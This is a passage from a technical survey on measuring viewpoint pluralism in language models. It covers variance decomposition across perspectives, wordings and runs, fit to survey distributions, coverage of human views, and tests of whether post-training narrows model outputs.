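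Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) show in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* how human sampling error can create a false finding. They asked eight models to estimate how groups answered 15 Pew surveys, including combined groups such as Black Republicans. To estimate this error, they randomly split each group of real respondents in half and measured the distance between the two halves' answers.

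| Attributes that define the group | Distance between random halves of the human group | GPT-4o-mini's distance from the group |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.079 | 0.212 |
| Two | 0.120 | 0.238 |
| Three | 0.147 | 0.269 |

GPT-4o-mini's error rises as groups become more specific, but the noise in the human data rises by about as much. Rare combinations such as Republican atheists no longer seemed especially hard to simulate once the researchers accounted for the small number of respondents. Estimating the noise by comparing two halves of a group overstates it somewhat, because each half contains only half the respondents.

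The model's own estimates were also noisy. Two runs for the same group and question differed by 0.119 on average, but averaging over many questions nearly eliminated the difference. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) used repeated runs to rule out sampling noise as the explanation for the gap between models and human experts.

### Individual agreement and distributional fit

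A model can agree with more individuals while matching the population less well. Replacing the undecided model with the one that always says "yes" would raise agreement with a randomly chosen person from 52% to 60%, but it would also increase the total variation distance from 0 to 0.4. Correcting for chance agreement removes this apparent gain, since neither model does better than chance, but agreeing with individuals and matching the population can still conflict.

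Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, found such a conflict in data on vaccine attitudes. They had three models predict the answers of 340 people in the US General Social Survey from six personal characteristics. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and they used its most common answer. They varied where party identification appeared in the profile and compared casual prompts with formal ones that listed the profile as labelled fields.

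For confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, the formal prompts raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals by 0.046 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). But they moved its distribution 0.036 scale points further from the human one (95% interval 0.008 to 0.066). Its squared errors rose slightly, so the higher agreement came from a change in the spread and average of its predictions, not from greater accuracy. The formal prompts brought the distributions of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash closer to the human one.

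Such conflicts were uncommon in the study. Of 24 comparisons between prompts, 17 showed a clear change in distributional fit, and 15 of those were improvements. But because the exceptions depended on the model, a prompt that works for one model still needs testing on another.

The study also shows why consistency and spread need separate measurements. GPT-5.4-mini was the least consistent model across runs, yet its predictions for different people had only about a quarter of the human variance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was very consistent, but its predictions about vaccine safety had 1.64 times the human variance. It predicted that 34% of people would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did.

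Training can improve distributional fit more directly. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on the shares of people who gave each answer to Pew questions. The trained model's average Wasserstein distance on new questions was 0.13. The original model's average across the dataset was 0.22, and choosing the single best temperature for all questions reduced that only to 0.17.

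The improvement carried over to other topics. Training on questions about politics, for example, improved the match on questions about trust in institutions. But the training made the model worse at a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A second version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on that test but cut off about a third of its short stories and often told jokes without a punchline.

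Jo's training objective rewards only the correct total shares, so the mixed and undecided models would both satisfy it perfectly. A developer who wanted the mixed model would need data that links several answers from the same person, or at least from the same group.

### A large response to a persona can be a wrong one

For steerable pluralism, a researcher needs the perspective variance and evidence that the model's perspectives differ in the same way as real ones. Wu and Bodhwani suggest a simple test of whether a persona prompt helps:

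improvement = distance from the group without the persona − distance with the persona

Suppose 60% of the population and 70% of students support a voting age of 16. A model says "yes" 60% of the time without a persona and 95% of the time when asked to answer as a student. The persona moves its answers in the right direction, but their distance from real students' answers rises from 0.10 to 0.25, so the improvement is −0.15.

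When a question has several answers, direction can be partly right. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measure it with the cosine between the model's change and the real difference, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. If the model starts from the correct population shares, a change reduces the squared distance from the group only if:

size of the model's change < 2 × cosine × size of the real difference

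On a question about worry over paying bills, the change GPT-4o-mini made to its answers for people earning at least $100,000 had a cosine of 0.81 with the real difference. At that cosine, a change can improve accuracy only if it is less than 1.62 times as large as the real difference, and this one was about 2.5 times as large. Ignoring income would have been more accurate, even from a correct starting point. On a question about worry over jobs, the model made no change for Hispanic respondents, although 23% of them would have had to change their answers to match the population.

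Models also struggle to combine attributes, which a test of one attribute at a time would miss. In the Pew data, adding the separate differences for two attributes gives a good estimate of how people with both differ from the population. When given two attributes, however, a model usually made an error resembling the error for just one of them. This happened in 75% to 82% of cases across the eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 78%. In simulations, it was about 40% if the model combined the attributes and 84% if it used only one. The models dropped race and religion too often, even though these had the most influence on people's answers.

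In *PLURAL* (2026), training on country-specific data brought models closer to their target countries, but the targets were national averages. A model could match a country's average without reflecting the disagreement within that country.

### Coverage in free text

An Overton score needs a list of views that people actually hold. Wu and Bodhwani recommend two measures:

coverage = supported views in the response / all supported views

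validity = supported views in the response / all views in the response

Suppose people hold four views on the voting age and a response sets out five, of which three match. Its coverage, the share of people's views that it includes, is 75%, and its validity, the share of its views that people actually hold, is 60%. If only coverage were scored, a model could raise its score by inventing positions. Variation between runs and wordings is measurement error here, so a study should estimate how much of the variance in the coverage score comes from each. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher Overton scores tended to be less politically neutral, so a balanced tone is not enough to show that a response represents the range of views.

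*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) extracts views from free text without choosing the categories in advance. It groups sentences from Goodreads book reviews by meaning into "aspects", such as comments on the plot, then sorts the reviews into five "perspectives" by their mix of aspects. The table shows the percentage of groups from the human reviews that appeared at least once in the models' reviews.

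| Model | Aspects: temperature 0.7 | Aspects: temperature 1.5 | Aspects: personas | Perspectives: temperature 0.7 | Perspectives: temperature 1.5 | Perspectives: personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41 | 52 | 66 | 36 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 72 | 77 | 98 | 29 | 29 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 76 | 92 | 32 | 36 | 38 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 73 | 84 | 76 | 43 | 52 | 40 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59 | 74 | 69 | 38 | 45 | 44 |

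A separate set of human reviews covered 98% of the perspectives. With personas, Gemini mentioned 98% of the aspects, but it combined them in such similar ways that it covered only about a third of the perspectives. Personas helped the three larger models more than a high temperature did, and helped the two OLMo models less. The researchers treat coverage as a measure of Overton pluralism, but they counted it over many reviews, so someone who read a single review would not see that range.

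*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) also compared personas with temperature, using 100 open-ended questions and seven models. Giving each response a one-sentence persona that stated an occupation, such as elementary school teacher, produced most of the available increase in opinion diversity. Adding age, race and other details did not consistently help, and raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect. Random sampling alone also made sets of answers look different. When Yao split the answers from one condition into two random halves, about 30% of the opinion groups in one half had no close match in the other. The study had no human answers, so it does not show whether people hold the added opinions.

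A second human sample of the same size is a fairer benchmark for a model's coverage of human responses than 100% coverage. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) counted a human response as covered if at least one model response was close to it in meaning. In a task asking for unusual uses of everyday objects, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased five models' average coverage from 21% to 50%, compared with 89% for a second group of people.

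The higher temperature also reduced the share of model responses that resembled any human response, from 97% to 92%. The researchers suggest that responses outside the human range may be less useful. But only 90% of the second group's responses fell within the range, so at a temperature of 1.0 the models' responses were, on average, no more unusual than people's.

### Do only the outputs matter?

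Someone might argue that an evaluation should score only the distribution of a model's answers, because users see the answers but not the sources of their variance. On this view, no user can tell apart two models that both say "yes" 60% of the time.

That argument is right for a model that answers one question per user, always with the same prompt and settings. But a user who asks only once doesn't see the distribution either, because both the mixed and undecided models would give that person a single, one-sided answer. For this user, the range of views within the response matters more than the variation between runs. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* similarly argues that a model can answer correctly and still narrow people's access to knowledge by repeatedly offering only one valid explanation or framing.

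In most other uses, the variance components describe outputs that people do encounter. Someone who asks the same question twice will get conflicting answers from the undecided model 48% of the time, but consistent answers from the mixed model as long as the perspective stays fixed. At a temperature near zero, the undecided model will always answer "yes", while the mixed model will keep the 60/40 split if an operator assigns it personas in those proportions. Researchers can't predict either difference from a single distribution of answers, so those who report only that distribution should limit their claims to the prompt and settings they tested.

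### A reporting standard

Wu and Bodhwani propose that every study state which type of pluralism it tests, whose views it uses for comparison, how it collected both sets of answers, and which measure supports its claim. They also ask for group sizes and margins of error. A study that divides the variance should add the details below. The example uses the invented 800-call study from earlier, with approximate 95% intervals.

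| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults in one country, with the survey dates and weights |
| Perspectives | 40 life stories, sampled freely and treated as random |
| Wordings | 5, printed in full, with the method used to check that they are equivalent |
| Runs | 4 per combination, with the model version, dates, temperature, answer format and number of refusals |
| Variance components | Perspective 0.50 (0.32 to 0.85); wording 0.05 (0.01 to 0.45); perspective by wording 0.15 (0.11 to 0.21); run 0.30 (0.27 to 0.34) |
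| Human reference | 1,000 people who answered twice, two weeks apart, with an observed variance of 1.00 and a stable variance of 0.70 |

The dates matter because hosted models can change. When Huang and Lee repeated one prompt a month or two later, GPT-5.4-mini's distance from the human distribution on vaccine safety fell by 0.085.

The intervals can change the conclusion. In the example, the study would need more perspectives to show that the model understates disagreement. The model's perspective variance is 71% of the stable human variance, which suggests understatement, but the interval runs from 46% to 121%, even before allowing for error in the human figure.

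## Testing whether post-training narrows a model

Researchers often report that post-training narrows a language model, but they use "narrows" for several different changes. A model can become more consistent from run to run without portraying people as more alike. It can also give the same answer every time and still be able to report accurately how public opinion divides. The variance components help separate four claims.

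| Claim | What to compare before and after post-training |
|---|---|
| 1. Answers vary less between runs | Run-to-run variance, with perspective, question and wording fixed |
| 2. Perspectives differ less when a prompt steers the model | Perspective variance on each question |
| 3. A single response contains fewer views | The share of people's views that one response covers |
| 4. The model knows less about what people think | The error in its estimate of how many people give each answer |

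### When the total falls but perspectives move apart

Suppose a base model and its post-trained version answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, from the same perspectives and with the same wordings. The figures are invented.

| Component | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Wording | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Run | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Run-to-run variance fell by five-sixths, so claim 1 is true here, but perspective variance rose by half, so claim 2 is false. Someone who pooled all the answers would see the variance fall by 55% and might wrongly conclude that the model had lost more than half of its range of views.

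Collecting one answer per perspective wouldn't reveal the mistake. If a change of wording shifts every perspective equally, a study with a single wording would find a variance of 0.80 between the base model's answers (0.20 + 0.60) and 0.40 between the post-trained model's (0.30 + 0.10). Post-training would appear to have halved the variance between perspectives.

### From several one-sided responses to one balanced response

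The early evidence mostly concerned total spread. Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's outputs less varied, both for one prompt and across prompts. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which base models matched people's answers to opinion surveys more closely than post-trained models did. The 2024 roadmap that defined the three kinds of pluralism reported a similar gap. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this gap to low entropy, since post-trained models tend to put most of their probability on one answer. A total distribution can't show whether the lost variety was between runs or between perspectives.

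Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that after post-training, much of the variety that had appeared across a model's responses appears within individual responses instead. They put 434 controversial questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its chat version. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4 classified the responses as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's responses took one side, while most of the chat model's responses presented both. The chat model's five responses to a question also usually took the same stance.

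The chat responses were about 11 times as long as the base responses, so they had more room for a second view. Lake and colleagues checked what the chat model left out on 50 other open-ended questions. Base responses that contained information missing from the chat response tended to be unhelpful.

These results support claim 1 and count against claim 3. They don't show that the views in a "both" response are the ones people hold, and a response can cover more views than a base model's response while still omitting much of the range of human views. Grief-Albert and colleagues cite 2026 work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which post-trained models underrepresented the spread of human viewpoints on subjective questions.

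Lake and colleagues also gave the base model three example questions with good answers. Its responses became more alike even though its weights hadn't changed. The average vocabulary overlap between two responses rose from 0.17 to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the chat model. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from making clear what kind of response is wanted.

### Two answers from each simulated person

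Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, came closest to testing claim 2. They adapted the human study of word-color associations by having 150 simulated individuals name, twice, the color they most associated with each of 199 words. In the main experiment, they gave each individual a different opening context, such as a persona with a stated race, gender, home town, age and occupation.

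The researchers chose five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In each pair, one model had been trained further on human or AI preferences. In four pairs, the other model was already instruction-tuned, so only the fifth pair, Llama 2 and its chat version, compared a base model with a post-trained one. Llama 2 gave too many invalid answers to include in the results, and so did Tulu on the color task. That left three complete pairs for the color task, none with a base model.

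For each word, their diversity index is:

index = average over individuals of |own distance − population distance| / √2

An individual's distance is the perceptual distance between the two colors they chose. The population distance is the average distance between colors that different individuals chose. People scored 15.82 on the index, and no model came close. Preference training lowered the index by 0.495 on average, or about 3% of the human score. The Gemma models were an exception when the researchers varied only the temperature.

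The index is flawed because it is positive even when individuals don't differ. By chance, some people's two answers are closer together than average and others' are further apart. The formula takes the absolute difference for each individual, so both kinds of deviation count as diversity.

The size of this effect is easiest to calculate on a one-dimensional scale. Suppose everyone draws answers from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average distance between two answers is 2σ/√π, or 1.13σ, whether they come from one person or two. The distance between one person's two answers differs from this average by 0.68σ on average, and dividing by √2 gives an index of about 0.48σ. If the answers vary equally in all three dimensions of color space, the index is about 0.54σ. The index would then fall by 0.495 if σ fell by only about one unit, on a scale where extremely different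 colors are about 100 units apart.

The index can even move in the wrong direction. In the invented example, with one wording and normally distributed answers, it falls from 0.39 for the base model to 0.28 for the post-trained model, while perspective variance rises from 0.20 to 0.30.

When Murthy and colleagues varied only the temperature, all 150 simulated individuals received the same prompt, so they could differ only by chance. A higher temperature still raised the index, which suggests that noise raises it. The lower index after preference training could therefore reflect less randomness, more similar individuals, or both.

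As control opening contexts, the researchers used unrelated sentences from Wikipedia and scrambled versions of them. These raised diversity more than the personas did, so even with a better index, much of the apparent difference between personas might come from changing the text.

The same data could provide a sounder estimate. The between-individual variance is half the difference between the average squared distance across individuals and the average squared distance within them. This estimate averages zero if individuals don't differ. The contexts would still need the irrelevant-text control.

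A second task gives somewhat better support for claim 2. Simulated individuals judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and a statistical model looked for groups of individuals with different concepts, which random variation alone is less likely to create. Preference training lowered the estimated probability that there was more than one concept by 0.079. For people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, but most models showed no such increase. This comparison also lacks the Llama 2 base model, so the result concerns the later stages of post-training.

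### Lost errors and lost alternatives

The evidence for claim 1 is much stronger. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) sampled 200 answers to each of many short descriptions of people. Answers from instruction-tuned models varied less than those from human respondents. Base models' answers varied more than those of the instruction-tuned models, but far more of them were invalid. The comparison with humans is imperfect because it compares differences between people with variation across one model's repeated answers.

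Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through every stage of post-training. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and used software to measure how much the outputs differed in meaning. Olmo 3 has a Think version, which reasons before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

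| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Training on preferences between answers | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38 | 34 |

The same sequence of methods removed diversity at different points in Think and Instruct. Think learned from the outputs of two teacher models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider set of sources. This suggests that the training data matters, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because Instruct's training started from the Think model after Think's first stage. Instruct therefore regained some of the variety that Think had lost.

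Turning off Think's written reasoning didn't restore diversity. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model preserved 93% of its diversity, but the resulting models solved only 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 93% for Think.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. A base model that gets nine of 16 answers right may make seven different errors, and removing them makes the outputs more alike without removing any good alternative. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers by calculating diversity once for all outputs and once for correct outputs only.

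| Task | Share of the lost diversity that remained lost among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Following instructions with checkable requirements | 83% |
| Math problems | 57% to 64% |
| MBPP programming problems | 38% |
| HumanEval programming problems | Less than 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the measured loss of diversity in meaning came from fewer wrong answers, while on instruction following most of it was real narrowing. These results support claim 1 even after allowing for better answers, but much more strongly for instruction following than for HumanEval.

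The same separation isn't possible for opinions because contested questions have no answer key. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Its outputs still tended to contradict one another, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the outputs expressed different stances or were incoherent. Having the model answer repeatedly from fixed perspectives would help distinguish the two.

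Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested a way to prevent this narrowing. They pretrained models on documents with short tags for features such as topic, setting and location. In post-training, they taught the models to write responses that fit the tags, but excluded the tags themselves from the training objective in nearly all examples, to preserve the wide range of tags learned in pretraining. In use, the model samples tags and then writes a response to match.

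In stories from a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the average entropy of features such as genre and location fell from 8.56 before post-training to 6.88 after ordinary training on example answers. With the tags it was 8.30, which closed about 85% of the gap. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was almost the same with tags (62.3%) as without (62.4%).

This is further evidence for claim 1 and shows that post-training needn't cause so large a loss. Springer and colleagues held no perspective fixed, so the stories aren't evidence for or against claim 2. A variant with tags for a person's outlook could test that claim by keeping the same tags across several questions.

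### Do perspectives become more alike?

Studies that steer models toward particular people give conflicting results on claim 2. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) used personas based on respondents to the World Values Survey in 12 countries. Each persona answered at a temperature of zero. For each question in each country, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the personas' answers by the standard deviation of the human answers.

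| Stage | Ratio to the human standard deviation | Answers that matched the respondent's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After training on example answers | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After training on preferences | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6% |

The first stage of post-training removed half of the spread. A ratio of 0.59 corresponds to about 35% of the human variance. The spread was similar for Western and non-Western countries before that stage, but afterwards the ratio was 0.81 for Western countries and 0.43 for non-Western ones.

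This seems to strongly support claim 2, but the base model's extra spread didn't make it better at predicting individuals. Always choosing each question's most common answer would have matched 52.6% of respondents, more than any model in the table did. With one answer and one wording per persona, the data can't show how much of the base model's spread came from the people described and how much from arbitrary reactions to the text.

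Grief-Albert and colleagues found the opposite for broad groups. They compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey, sampling free-text answers for six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. Differences between groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models and about twice their real size after post-training. Random variation probably doesn't explain this, because it would inflate the differences more in the base models, whose answers varied more.

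The differences between groups were larger in the post-trained models but matched the human differences less closely. The pattern of which groups were close together and which were far apart correlated with the human pattern at 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained ones. Claim 2 is false for these groups, but post-training caricatured them rather than representing them better.

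Both results could be right. A model can exaggerate the gap between parties while making members of each party nearly identical, as in the earlier invented example, so claim 2 may hold within groups but fail between them. Because the studies used different models and questions, only an experiment that measures both kinds of variance could confirm this.

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one detail of a persona at a time and measured the change in the log odds of one answer over another. Across seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average effect after post-training was 0.76 to 4.96 times as large as before. In OLMo-3, training on example answers strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of persona detail and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

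A larger effect on log odds doesn't always mean more perspective variance. A persona detail that raises the log odds of "yes" from 0 to 2 raises its probability from 50% to 88%. An equal increase in log odds, from 4 to 6, raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%. If post-training pushes every persona toward the same answer, their answers can become more alike even as each detail has a stronger effect on log odds.

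Some of the strengthening may also be sharpening. Zhou and colleagues could account for most of the change in preference training by multiplying every persona effect by the same number. Lowering the temperature does the same on a question with two answers. It can also raise perspective variance, as it did for the two leaning groups, from 0.09 to 0.25. In a separate comparison with human surveys, choosing the model that responded more strongly to personas could worsen the match with people. Adjusting the temperature removed most of the worsening but did not correct errors in how the groups ranked.

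Another way to steer a model is to show it examples of a person's earlier answers. Sorensen and colleagues tested this in *Spectrum Tuning* with three model families. On tasks such as predicting a particular person's next survey answer, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. This shows worse steering but doesn't settle claim 2, because a less accurate model may portray people as too similar or too different.

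The method that gives the paper its name trains a base model on many outputs from the same source, such as one person's answers or repeated draws from one random distribution. The model learns to predict each output from a description and the earlier outputs. Sorensen and colleagues compared models with target distributions, most of them human, on seven new datasets. The instruction-tuned model was further from the target than the base model in 20 of 21 comparisons, while the model trained with the new method matched or improved on the base model in 20 of 21. Because the models received no persona, these results fit claim 1, and again suggest that the narrowing depends on the kind of training.

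To examine claim 2, *PLURAL* adapted a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to data from each of five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe), then scored the models' answers to everyday dilemmas on nine cultural dimensions. Two real countries differed by an average of 0.494 points on a seven-point scale, while two adapted models differed by only 0.089, so the models had acquired 18% of the differences between countries. Training on the preferred responses alone, instead of on pairs of better and worse responses, raised this to 23%, and a second pass through the data raised it to 30%.

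All five copies started as the same model, so the training created these differences. The result supports claim 2 only indirectly, because it shows that a common training method is poor at creating distinct perspectives, not that post-training destroys the ones in a base model.

### Knowledge that sampling doesn't reveal

Claim 4 has the least support. Grief-Albert and colleagues also asked their models to state what share of each group would choose each answer. The table shows how far these estimates and the sampled answers were from the Pew results, measured by average total variation distance.

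| Model | Estimates, base | Estimates, post-trained | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

Post-training made the sampled answers worse in every pair, but it improved the percentages the models stated in the two larger pairs. The baseline of giving every answer an equal share had an error of 0.271. The improvement counts against the idea that narrower samples mean lost knowledge, but it doesn't prove that post-training added knowledge of public opinion, because base models are worse at following an instruction to state percentages. OLMo-2's sampling error grew at each stage of training, which is also evidence about how it produces answers rather than what it knows.

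### A test of all four claims

A direct test needs a model family, such as Olmo 3, whose developers have released the version from each training stage. Each version should answer the same several wordings of each question from the same perspectives, with at least two runs per combination. Developers of the leading commercial models don't release the base versions, so those models can't be tested this way and the result might not apply to them.

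Because base models have no chat format, the researcher could present every perspective as the opening of an interview transcript, which all versions can continue, and then repeat part of the study in the chat format for the post-trained versions. Each version also needs its own irrelevant openings, because post-training may change how strongly a model reacts to unrelated text. The main comparison should use a temperature of 1 throughout. A second comparison could adjust the temperatures until run-to-run variance is equal across versions. If a difference in perspective variance then disappears, sharpening is a likely explanation.

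The researcher should compare the components themselves rather than their shares of the total, because one component's share can rise just because the others shrink. In the invented example, the perspective share rises from 20% to 67%, but it would have risen to 57% even if perspective variance had stayed at 0.20.

The comparison also needs uncertainty intervals. Hardy and Kim get theirs from a Bayesian model by calculating reliability repeatedly from plausible sets of variance components. The same approach works for the ratio of two versions' perspective variances. With 40 different perspectives for each version, an observed ratio of 1.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 2.8, even with no other noise, so the study couldn't rule out a fall in perspective variance.

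Using the same perspectives for both versions makes the comparison more precise. A study that drew separate perspectives for each version would need about 190 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.5. With the same perspectives for both, it would need only about 100 if their average answers correlated at 0.7 between versions. Both figures assume normally distributed averages and no measurement noise, so a real study would need somewhat more.

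Unequal answer quality could produce the whole pattern by itself. Suppose the post-trained model in the example has a perspective variance of 0.30, a run-to-run variance of 0.10 and an average answer of 3. Suppose the base model is identical, except that 20% of its answers are unrelated to the question and spread evenly across the five options. Its perspective variance would be 0.19 and its run-to-run variance 0.53, close to the 0.20 and 0.60 in the example. These unrelated answers alone would make the base model seem to have weaker perspectives and more indecision.

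Helping a model with the format can also reverse the result of a comparison. Sorensen and colleagues counted the different valid outputs among 100 attempts at tasks with many possible answers.

| Prompt | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 |

The base models seemed narrower without examples because most of their outputs were invalid, but with examples they produced more than twice as many valid alternatives. To make the test fair, researchers should therefore give every version the same examples, choose ones that don't favor one opinion, and report the share of valid answers for each perspective. For multiple-choice questions, they can instead read the probabilities of the valid options and rescale them to add up to 1. They should also report the total before rescaling, because it was only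 about 50% for Sorensen and colleagues' base models.

Claims 3 and 4 need separate prompts. For claim 3, each version of the model should answer the same open question with and without a length limit, and the researcher should score the answers against a list of views collected from people. For claim 4, each version should estimate what share of people give each answer to survey questions published after its training data ended. Base models may need examples of the percentage format, and the figures in those examples should vary so that the models can't score well by copying them.
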